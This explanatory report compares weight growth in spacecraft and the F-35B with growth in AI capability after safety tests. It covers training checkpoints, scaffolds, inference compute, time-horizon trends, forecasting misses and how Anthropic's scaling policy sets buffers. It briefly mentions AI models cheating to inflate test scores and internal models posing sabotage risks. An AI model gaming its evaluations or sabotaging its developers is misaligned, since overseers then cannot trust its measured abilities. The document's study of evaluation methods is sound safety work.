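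Engineers also saved weight by lowering the factor of safety for landing. The specification required 1.5, but they used 1.35 for the most likely landing loads and as little as 1.0 for the least likely. NASA later simulated about 300 landings and found that the structure had a factor above 1.5, because the original loads had been too pessimistic.

The main structure had no problems on any of the ten missions that Weiss reviewed. The Apollo 12 lander had weight to spare, and NASA raised the allowance for scientific equipment from 136 to 156 kg. Its managers agreed in advance that if the lander got heavier again, the extra equipment would be removed first.

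### Apollo's service module

The service module started with less room than the lander. In December 1962 its limit was 5,216 kg without propellant and its estimated weight was 4,629 kg, which left room for 13 percent growth. NASA then cut the limit twice, to 4,627 kg, but the module stayed below its limit in 12 of the 13 quarterly records up to December 1965. It was 56 kg over in September 1965 and back under the limit by December.

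The module managed this because its estimated weight never rose more than about 1 percent above the December 1962 figure. However, it was always above its target weight from March 1963 until NASA stopped reporting targets in 1964, by as much as 12 percent.

North American Aviation started work on the service module about a year before Grumman started on the lander, so the service module's early estimates may have come from a more mature design. The head start cannot be the whole explanation, because North American started the command module at the same time as the service module, and the command module went over its limit in 1963. NASA eventually raised that limit by 16 percent. Heineman and Livingston blame the module's growth mainly on the new technology it needed to return from deep space.

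The service module's good record may not have lasted. In April 1966 NASA reported that the command and service modules together were more than 180 kg over their combined limit, and it forecast that the overrun would exceed 630 kg. The figures do not show how much of the excess was in each module.

### The F-35B

The F-35B is the version of the F-35 that can take off from a short runway and land vertically. Its weight limit came from performance requirements. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Weight Watchers*, the overweight design did not meet its specification for landing speed, especially when a pilot returned with unused weapons.

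To keep the aircraft cheap, the programme used off-the-shelf parts and shared many parts among the three versions. Such parts tend to be heavier than purpose-made ones. Lockheed Martin's estimates included an allowance for this extra weight, but Art Sheridan, who later led the effort to lighten the aircraft, said the actual penalty "was higher than we thought".

Engineers had evidence of the problem well before they stopped work. They calculated the airframe's weight from the volume and density of its parts and compared it with a forecast based on earlier aircraft. At that stage they expected the calculated weight to be 20 to 25 percent above the forecast and considered this acceptable, but it was 30 percent above, as Lewis reported for Flightglobal, an aviation news site. The preliminary design review, about 18 months after development began in October 2001, also revealed serious design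 problems.

The forecast was too low partly because it was based on earlier aircraft that were unlike the F-35B. The F-35B's fuselage holds both weapons bays and a large lift fan for vertical landing. These take up space that the load-bearing structure needs, so engineers had to build a heavier structure around them.

Trimble, also writing for Flightglobal, reported that the F-35B was in danger of missing its performance requirements after the fourth of five planned weight reviews. A Lockheed Martin official suggested developing the simpler versions first, to allow time for a better propulsion system. On 7 April 2004, with the F-35B nearly 1,360 kg over its projected weight, the company halted work on all three versions.

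It then assigned 550 engineers to the STOVL (short take-off and vertical landing) Weight Attack Team. One panel replaced the usual series of review boards, so an engineer could present a change and get a decision in a single meeting. The company also paid employees for ideas, eventually $100 for each one it accepted and $500 for each pound saved. The average change saved less than 3 kg. In October 2004 the Pentagon approved more than 500 changes.

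The team removed 1,225 kg from the F-35B. About 450 kg of excess weight had come from joints that would have let workers snap the main sections together. Without these joints, assembly took longer and cost more. The original specification was for two 1,000-pound bombs in the internal bays, but plans had since grown to two 2,000-pound bombs. The team asked to go back to the original specification, and the programme office agreed. The office refused to lower the maximum manoeuvring load of 7 g or to remove some of the fire-suppression equipment.

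More thrust and other propulsion improvements let the aircraft carry another 270 kg without making it any lighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The F-35, Ready for Prime Time?*.

### What the F-35B redesign cost

The redesign delayed the programme by about 18 months and added $4.9 billion to development costs, according to GAO's *Opportunity to Reduce Risks in the Joint Strike Fighter Program* (2005). The critical design reviews slipped by 16 to 22 months. The added cost comes to about $4 million for each kilogram removed from the F-35B, although the redesign also lightened the other two versions. The rewards for employees' ideas had cost only $1.2 million by February 2006.

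Lockheed Martin said in *With Weight Issues Resolved, F-35 Focus Turns To Production* (2004) that it expected the new design to meet or exceed all its performance requirements. Six months later, GAO reported that the programme office expected to meet the most important requirements, but that preliminary data still showed the design missing several specifications for speed, manoeuvrability and visibility to radar. Officials would not know for certain whether they had solved the weight problem until they weighed a finished aircraft, which they planned to do in mid-2007.

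To stop the weight from coming back, Lockheed Martin created a permanent weight management office, whose director said the aircraft's weight had stayed flat from October 2004 to May 2006. Rear Admiral Steven Enewold, who ran the programme for the Pentagon, worried that the team might have removed "good weight", the structure that makes an aircraft durable. He could not be sure until flight tests were over.

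### Orion and Ares I

NASA designed the Orion capsule to launch on Ares I, a new rocket that was still in development, as part of Constellation, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon. According to NASASpaceflight's *Saving spaceship Orion* (2007), the rocket's lifting power limited Orion's total mass, and the parachutes limited the mass of the part that returned to Earth.

GAO's director for NASA work told Congress that Ares I and Orion had both gained weight, and that every change to one affected the other (Chaplain, 2008, *Ares I and Orion Project Risks and Key Indicators to Measure Progress*). NASA was still defining the mass requirements for both vehicles a few months before their preliminary design reviews. It had planned to limit risk by reusing proven technology, but it dropped the Space Shuttle's main engine in favour of a new one and found that it could not recreate Apollo's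 heat shield material.

In autumn 2007 NASA reduced Orion to the minimum that could fly a lunar mission and called the result the Zero Base Vehicle. It was supposed to remain safe if any one safety-critical part failed, but the systems needed only to complete the mission had no backups. Chaplain describes this version as unsafe for people. NASA first added back the systems that protected the crew, then compared other equipment by its weight and how much it improved the chance of success.

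This process changed one of the main requirements. NASA had planned for Orion to land on solid ground, but saved 680 kg by having it land in water. Doug Cooke, the NASA official in charge of exploration systems, ruled out reducing the crew and called the weight problem "manageable" in Defense Daily's *Costs, Options For Reducing Gap Between Shuttles, Orion, Detailed In NASA Study*.

Even after the redesign, GAO's *Constellation Program Cost and Schedule Will Remain Uncertain* (2009) still listed Orion's mass among the programme's considerable hurdles. By then NASA had delayed Orion's preliminary design review by a year and its first crewed flight by six months, and had deferred work on lunar missions. Funding shortfalls and vibration in Ares I also contributed to the programme's troubles, so it is hard to say how much of the delay weight caused. The US government cancelled Constellation in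 2010, and Orion later flew on a larger rocket, the Space Launch System.

### Where the excess weight came from

The F-35B is the clearest case of a poor estimate. Its designers set too low an allowance for the weight of cheap and shared parts, and their forecasting methods did not suit the aircraft. New requirements, such as larger bombs, played a smaller part. Under MacKenzie and Burgess's scheme, the larger bombs would have counted against the customer's reserve.

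The lander's second overrun came mostly from changes that NASA made for safety and redundancy when Grumman had almost no weight margin left. The 1,066 kg margin of March 1964 would have covered even the largest increase expected from the mock-up review.

Orion struggled partly because it had no stable weight limit. If the rocket's capacity and the capsule's requirements are both changing, engineers cannot tell how much margin they have.

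The service module started with less room than the lander, so the amount of room at the start does not explain why it did better. The Air Force table of 2018 would have rated both red, the rating for a combined allowance and margin of 19 percent or less at authority to proceed. The comparison is rough for the lander because its figures include propellant and the table covers dry mass. Still, the service module shows that a project can start with too little room by today's standards and stay within its limit if its design hardly grows.

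### What each response cost

| | Remove weight | Remove functions | Raise the limit | Accept lower performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Module | 1,100 kg in 1965 | Data link and water transfer | Up 26% in three years | Lower safety factors for landing |
| F-35B | 1,225 kg in 2004 | 2,000-pound bombs | Propulsion gains worth 270 kg | Lower manoeuvring load, proposed but refused |
| Orion | Zero-base redesign | Landing on solid ground | Larger rocket, after Ares I ended | Fewer backup systems in the minimum design |

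Removing weight late is slow because each change saves little. It would take about 250 average F-35B changes to save as much as Orion saved by landing in water. Early changes can be much easier. When the lunar lander was still at the mock-up stage, two NASA engineers designed a harness that let the astronauts fly it standing up, so NASA could leave out the seats. This saved weight and gave the crew a better view. By the time SWIP began, most of the design was finished and Grumman was machining metal off individual fittings.

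Removing a function can save a lot of weight at once, but the customer has to agree. Sheridan described asking the customer as a last resort and said engineers first had to prove that their other solutions had failed. The F-35 programme office accepted smaller bombs but not a lower manoeuvring load, and NASA gave up landing on solid ground but would not reduce the crew size.

Accepting lower performance can postpone the cost instead of avoiding it, as the extra maintenance on the F-35's engine showed.

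Raising the limit requires spare capacity somewhere else. Apollo could raise its limits repeatedly because the Saturn V turned out to be more powerful than NASA had first assumed, and NASA later raised the rocket's payload again, to 44,500 kg. Orion's designers could not count on spare capacity on Ares I, which had weight problems of its own.

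## How much does AI capability grow after an assessment?

After an assessment, the capability people can get from an AI model may hardly change, or it may rise by as much as a year of new models would bring. In recent tests, swapping one well-made set of supporting software for another made no significant difference to the performance of two leading models. Giving models twenty times as much computation for each task made them look about a year more advanced. Researchers have measured many such changes one at a time, but they have no equivalent of NASA's records of spacecraft from first estimate to launch.

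### Three kinds of growth and one kind of error

A model gains ability during training, so a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from late in a training run may do things that an earlier one could not. After training, developers and users can raise the model's performance with post-training enhancements: fine-tuning (a short period of extra training), new tools, more computation per answer, or a better scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to its tools. Eventually the developer replaces the model with a successor.

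A test can also miss an ability that the model already had. This measurement error is called under-elicitation. Correcting it does not make the model more capable, just as correcting a scale that reads 10 kg low does not make a satellite heavier. Weighing errors can be too high or too low, but errors in testing AI mostly make a model look weaker than it is. The main exception is cheating, which can make a score too high.

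The same experiment can be evidence of growth or of under-elicitation. Suppose an assessor stops a model after 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but it would have succeeded with 50 million. If users could already afford 50 million tokens, the test under-elicited the model. If they can afford that many only a year later, after prices have fallen, the capability available to them has grown.

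### Growth between checkpoints

There is little public evidence about capability growth within a training run. In one case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, and based its initial evaluation on the older one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack.

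A small improvement could produce such a result. One of the ranges has 32 steps. If a model had to complete all of them in a row and had a 95 percent chance of completing each, it would finish 19 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it would finish 52 percent of the time.

A forum post, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), also suggests small differences. Looking at a chart of scores for unreleased Anthropic models, the user guessed that two of them were checkpoints of models Anthropic had released. The checkpoints' scores differed from those of the released models by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress on an index that was rising by 29 points a year. This is weak evidence, because the user paired the models by matching dates.

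### The compute-equivalent gain

Post-training enhancements are better documented, but researchers report their effects in different units. One technique might add 10 points to a mathematics score and another 5 points to a reading score. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) introduced a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

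The estimate takes four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with computation *C*.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the training computation *C′* that a model would need to reach that higher performance without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training computation, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Toolformer also had a translation tool, but its translation did not improve significantly, so the gain there was about 1, meaning none.

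The next table shows part of the range that Davidson and colleagues found.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training computation) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | 1 to more than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches many lines of attack | More than 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
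| Generating 100 answers and choosing the best | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned to follow instructions | None on many language tests, more than 3,900 at following instructions | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much computation as the original training. Many people can therefore afford to improve a leading model even though they could never afford to train one.

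These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took their data from published papers instead of running their own experiments, so they could often calculate only a lower bound. The bounds depend heavily on which models were available for comparison. Google's PaLM, for example, came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. If step-by-step reasoning lifted the 62-billion version above the largest, the gain was at least 540/62, or about 9. If it lifted the 8-billion version above the largest, the gain was at least 540/8, or about 67. Comparisons with the largest version could not give a bound between those two values.

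The papers also describe techniques that worked, often on the tests that suited them best, so averaging their gains would probably overstate what a typical enhancement adds. Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped newer models less. Developers now train models to reason this way before releasing them, so a current assessment already includes much of that gain.

In another respect, compute-equivalent gain understates growth, because some scaffolds let a model do things it could not do at all before. One system, for example, used GPT-4 to plan chemical experiments and run them through a laboratory robot. No amount of extra training would let a language model move a robot without such a scaffold, so the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

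### Better scaffolds

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested whether models perform better in commercial scaffolds than in METR's simpler default ones. METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and compared how difficult a task each model could complete there and in the default scaffold. Claude Code did better than the default in 50.7 percent of statistical resamples of the data, and Codex did better in only 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

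Other comparisons show larger effects. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software, the research group Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard of AI agents and concluded that the choice of scaffold can sometimes matter nearly as much as the choice of model.

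These findings are compatible if the large differences are mainly between poor scaffolds and good ones. METR compared commercial products with scaffolds it had already chosen to suit each model. An assessor who starts with a good scaffold probably leaves less room for later improvement. But METR tested the models working alone, whereas Claude Code and Codex are designed mainly for use with a human who checks the work.

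### More computation per answer

The largest recent gains on finished models came from letting them work for longer. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget for such tests. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced the older part with a summary. The model could submit an answer, revise it and submit again, up to 999 times. The team also used AISI's cybersecurity tests of ten models, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per task for short exercises and 100 million for a long simulated attack.

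AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the main results, some of them as time horizons. An 80 percent time horizon of two hours means a model has an 80 percent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

| Test | Change in token budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks, current frontier | 2.5 million to 50 million | Horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours |
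| Short cyber tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | Horizon rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Two software engineering tests | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rises by about 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 1 million to 5 million | Performance rises by about 22% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

A rise from 2 hours to 14 is 2.8 doublings. Using the smaller budget, AISI had estimated that the horizon of frontier models doubled every 4.7 months, so the extra tokens raised the horizon about as much as 13 months of new models would. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others because the longest task in this set takes a person 12 hours.

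Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts them off first. AISI estimates that its 32-step simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven earlier models on the two ranges and found that performance rose steadily each time the budget was multiplied and did not level off.

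Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so an allowance based on how much last year's models improved would be too small for this year's. Measured progress is therefore also faster when models are tested with more tokens. For models from the past year, AISI's trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Extra tokens do not always help. METR worried that it had given Opus 4.5 too few tokens in Claude Code, so it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. AISI found the largest gains where a model could check its own work, for instance by running a program. In some of the tests, the software also told the model whether each answer was right. An attacker trying to break into a computer gets similar feedback, but someone asking a hard factual question does not. Those tests may therefore overstate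 what an ordinary user would gain.

None of these experiments included fine-tuning, which produced large gains in some of the 2023 estimates. McFadyen and colleagues also deliberately kept their methods simple and describe the results as a lower bound.

### From one model to the next

The most widely used measure of growth between models is METR's 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. It runs each AI model six times on every task, then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time *t*. The curve can be written as:

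chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*]

Here *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on half of 4-hour tasks and 80 percent of 1-hour tasks. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and the model usually finishes much faster.

METR released a new set of tasks in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The next table compares this rate with earlier estimates, including those METR (2026) published when it last enlarged its set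 of tasks. Its final column converts each rate to growth over a year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, all models since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, models since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| METR, models since 2023, enlarged set of tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
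| AISI, short cyber tasks, later estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

The rate of growth is known more precisely than any one model's horizon. METR (2026) puts the usual uncertainty in a horizon at a factor of two in either direction, mainly because it had only about 230 tasks, and the choice of curve can lower a recent model's 50 percent horizon by up to another 35 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, although a systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all models equally does not change the estimated rate of improvement, but it can affect a developer's decision about whether one model has reached a fixed limit.

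The choice of tasks matters more. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it changed the task set, although the new figure is within the uncertainty of the first estimate. The longest tasks are the hardest to calibrate. Before the November update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

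The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

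### A fixed test of paid work

The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems because it uses real freelance projects. An AI agent's score is the percentage of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a score of 2.5 percent for the best agent. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

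Much of that rise came in one step. Anthropic's comparison gives about 21 percent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as either. The 13-month increase combines several kinds of growth, because the agents differed in their models, their scaffolds and how much computation they used. The cause of the improvement matters to an assessor because someone could add a better scaffold to a model that has already passed its safety tests, while a successor model would normally get its own tests.

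AI capability also grows unevenly across subjects, much as instruments gain more mass than radios. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

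### How well have people forecast capabilities?

Developers can predict some results before they train a model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also accurately forecast GPT-4's success rate on a group of coding problems from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computation. But the report also describes a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Loss is easier to forecast than the specific abilities that a safety assessment tests.

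Developers rarely publish such forecasts, so most public ones come from outsiders, who have both overestimated and underestimated growth. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled fairly strong arguments that models would reach an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The next forecast was too low. In January 2026 the best model on METR's chart, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance of it being below roughly 40. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the best models had horizons of about a working week, near the top of Cotra's range.

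Most of Cotra's error came from the choice of trend. Over 12 months, 5 hours grows to 18 at the long-run doubling time of 197 days, and to 34 at the more recent one of 131 days. Cotra started from the slower trend and raised the result only a little.

AISI had a similar experience in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for AI cyber capability fell from 8 months to about half that. A six-month projection based on an 8-month doubling time would have been about 30 percent lower than one based on 4.7 months.

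Forecasts like these already inform safety decisions. In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and called it on trend. It judged the risk from further development to be low, based partly on an aggressive extrapolation over the next six months, but warned that it could not rule out a sharp break in the trend. At a doubling time of 131 days, the longest horizon would have reached about 7 hours by the end of that period. Only three months in, METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was already well above 7 hours.

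Past rates may be a poor guide if AI speeds up AI research. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who had been among the more aggressive forecasters, called this very unexpected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

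### Is there a distribution of growth?

The spacecraft studies could calculate an average and a spread because each mission had a starting mass and a final mass in the same unit. For AI, the equivalent would be a set of models tested at release and again a year later, on the same tasks, with the best enhancements then available. McFadyen and colleagues come closest, since they went back to models up to about a year old. But they compared results at high budgets with results at typical budgets, not with the models' original assessment results.

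Without such pairs, researchers can give only wide ranges. The compute-equivalent gain from post-training enhancements runs from 1 to more than 3,900, depending on the technique and the test. Using twenty times as many tokens multiplied the time horizon on cyber tasks by six or seven, but extra tokens did not improve performance on medical questions. Estimates of yearly growth for successors run from about 3 to 10 times. Researchers can't combine these ranges into one distribution because they come from different tests in different units. For checkpoints, there are too few cases to give even a range.

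How often jumps happen is just as uncertain. According to ryan_greenblatt, much larger training runs had brought faster progress up to August 2025, but no very large jumps. Then two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, scored far above AISI's cyber trend. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend, and it will need results from later models to find out. It also could not measure the size of the jump well, because both models succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks.

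### Do benchmark gains carry over to dangerous capabilities?

The evidence is best for cyberattacks, because AISI measures them directly. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks is close to METR's 131 days (4.3 months) for a mix of mostly software tasks. Extra computation helped with both kinds of task. A large improvement on software tests is therefore a good reason to test a model's hacking ability again.

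In software and hacking, unlike many other tasks, the model can quickly find out whether it has succeeded. METR's new task set includes work that depends more on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, models are improving at such work. Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 borderline above its bar for designing evaluations, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

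Scores on automatically graded tests can also overstate practical ability. METR (2026) asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

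The gap may be very large for AI research, the capability that worries many developers most. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Employees may have given the models some impossible tasks, which would make the internal figures too low. Anthropic has not published comparable data.

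But ability can grow quickly even from a lower level. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent seven months earlier. Naam argues, however, that time horizons on real-world tasks are growing much more slowly than benchmark trends predict.

None of these studies measures growth in a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Scores on medical questions levelled off within the usual token budget, but answering a patient's question is very different from guiding laboratory work. The chemistry robot is a closer comparison. In that study, the scaffold created an ability that no test of the model alone could have shown.

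## Do AI developers already keep a buffer for capability growth?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all try to leave room for capability growth, but their current policies don't quantify it. In 2023, Anthropic published a target of a sixfold gap between the level that would trigger its tests and the level it considered dangerous. It dropped the figure a year later because it could not measure the gap reliably. The companies now rely on judgement, and have several times added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous.

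Under each policy, the developer sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it says a model needs stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. Because a model can improve between tests, the developer may also set a lower alert threshold to get a warning before the model reaches the capability threshold. The safety buffer is the distance the developer keeps between a model's assessed ability and the capability threshold.

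### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in technique. A developer can double a model's effective compute by using twice as much computation or by finding a method that needs half as much. Anthropic promised to test at every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run.

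Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests trigger at 100. In the worst case, a model passes a test at just under 100 and Anthropic tests it again at just under 400. The second test triggers, and effective compute can still grow by half before it reaches 600. Anthropic wanted this room so that training could continue during the tests.

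The scheme works only if the tests trigger at the right point. If the same model became dangerous at 300 units, it could pass a test at just under 100 units and be well past the dangerous level by the next one. Nobody can directly check whether the tests trigger at the right point until a dangerous model exists.

Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It counted some of these gains in advance. A model needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it was already dangerous, or if post-training techniques costing less than 1 percent of its total training cost could make it dangerous. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit was $1 million.

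That limit was high enough for most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, but the rule covered only techniques Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic acknowledged that later techniques might make a stolen model more dangerous, by an amount that was hard to estimate.

If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them. If a model already in use proved more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers. Anthropic expected that, because of the buffer, it would usually not have to withdraw the model altogether.

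### Why Anthropic dropped the number

Anthropic replaced this scheme in October 2024. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes what went wrong in the first year. In one area of risk, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish a sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict the distance with confidence, so it used observations and rough predictions. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's best performance (elicitation). For example, testers had not always let the model reason step by step. The latest round of tests had finished three days late.

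The new version dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1 percent rule, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, and the science of evaluation was too immature to determine precisely how large a buffer should be.

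Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required a full assessment when a model's effective compute had risen fourfold or when six months of fine-tuning and other enhancements had accumulated. Anthropic counted the enhancements in calendar time because it had no better measure of their effect. For the assessment, it had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. If it could not, it would treat the model as having passed the threshold.

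The argument had to leave "headroom" in case a customer fine-tuned the model or someone stole it in the months after testing. Anthropic also informally forecast how much further training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next assessment. It said these effects were very difficult to estimate.

Anthropic's growth estimates show why a longer interval and a sixfold buffer would have been incompatible. Its October 2024 policy, quoted in Zach Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year. More computation contributed a factor of 4.2, better algorithms 2.8, and post-training enhancements 3. Spread evenly over the year, those rates give the following growth.

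| Time since last assessment | Computation and algorithms | With post-training enhancements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 times | 2.4 times |
| 6 months | 3.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 7 months | 4.2 times | 8.0 times |

A sixfold buffer would have been ample at three months, but growth would have used up almost all of it at six months, and Anthropic allowed itself about another month to complete an assessment. The fourfold trigger would not have prompted an earlier assessment because it did not count post-training gains. However, the factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and Stein-Perlman thought it might be too high.

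Stein-Perlman also objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due. If it checked after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, it could miss the six-month mark without breaking the rule. He considered six months acceptable for now, but not once models came closer to being dangerous or progress sped up. Anthropic had suggested in 2023 that higher risk levels might call for testing at every doubling of effective compute.

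An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that the models had been significantly under-elicited but were too far below the thresholds for it to matter. That defence was reasonable in 2024, but it depends on a large buffer, and Anthropic had just stopped specifying one.

### From fixed triggers to Risk Reports

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again and removed the fixed triggers for assessment. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.

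The latest version, 3.4 (July 2026), requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It describes what the models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains.

Anthropic must produce an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research than any it has analysed, and it then has 30 days to publish. Anthropic does not define "significantly" with a number, and it no longer ties assessments to a multiple of effective compute.

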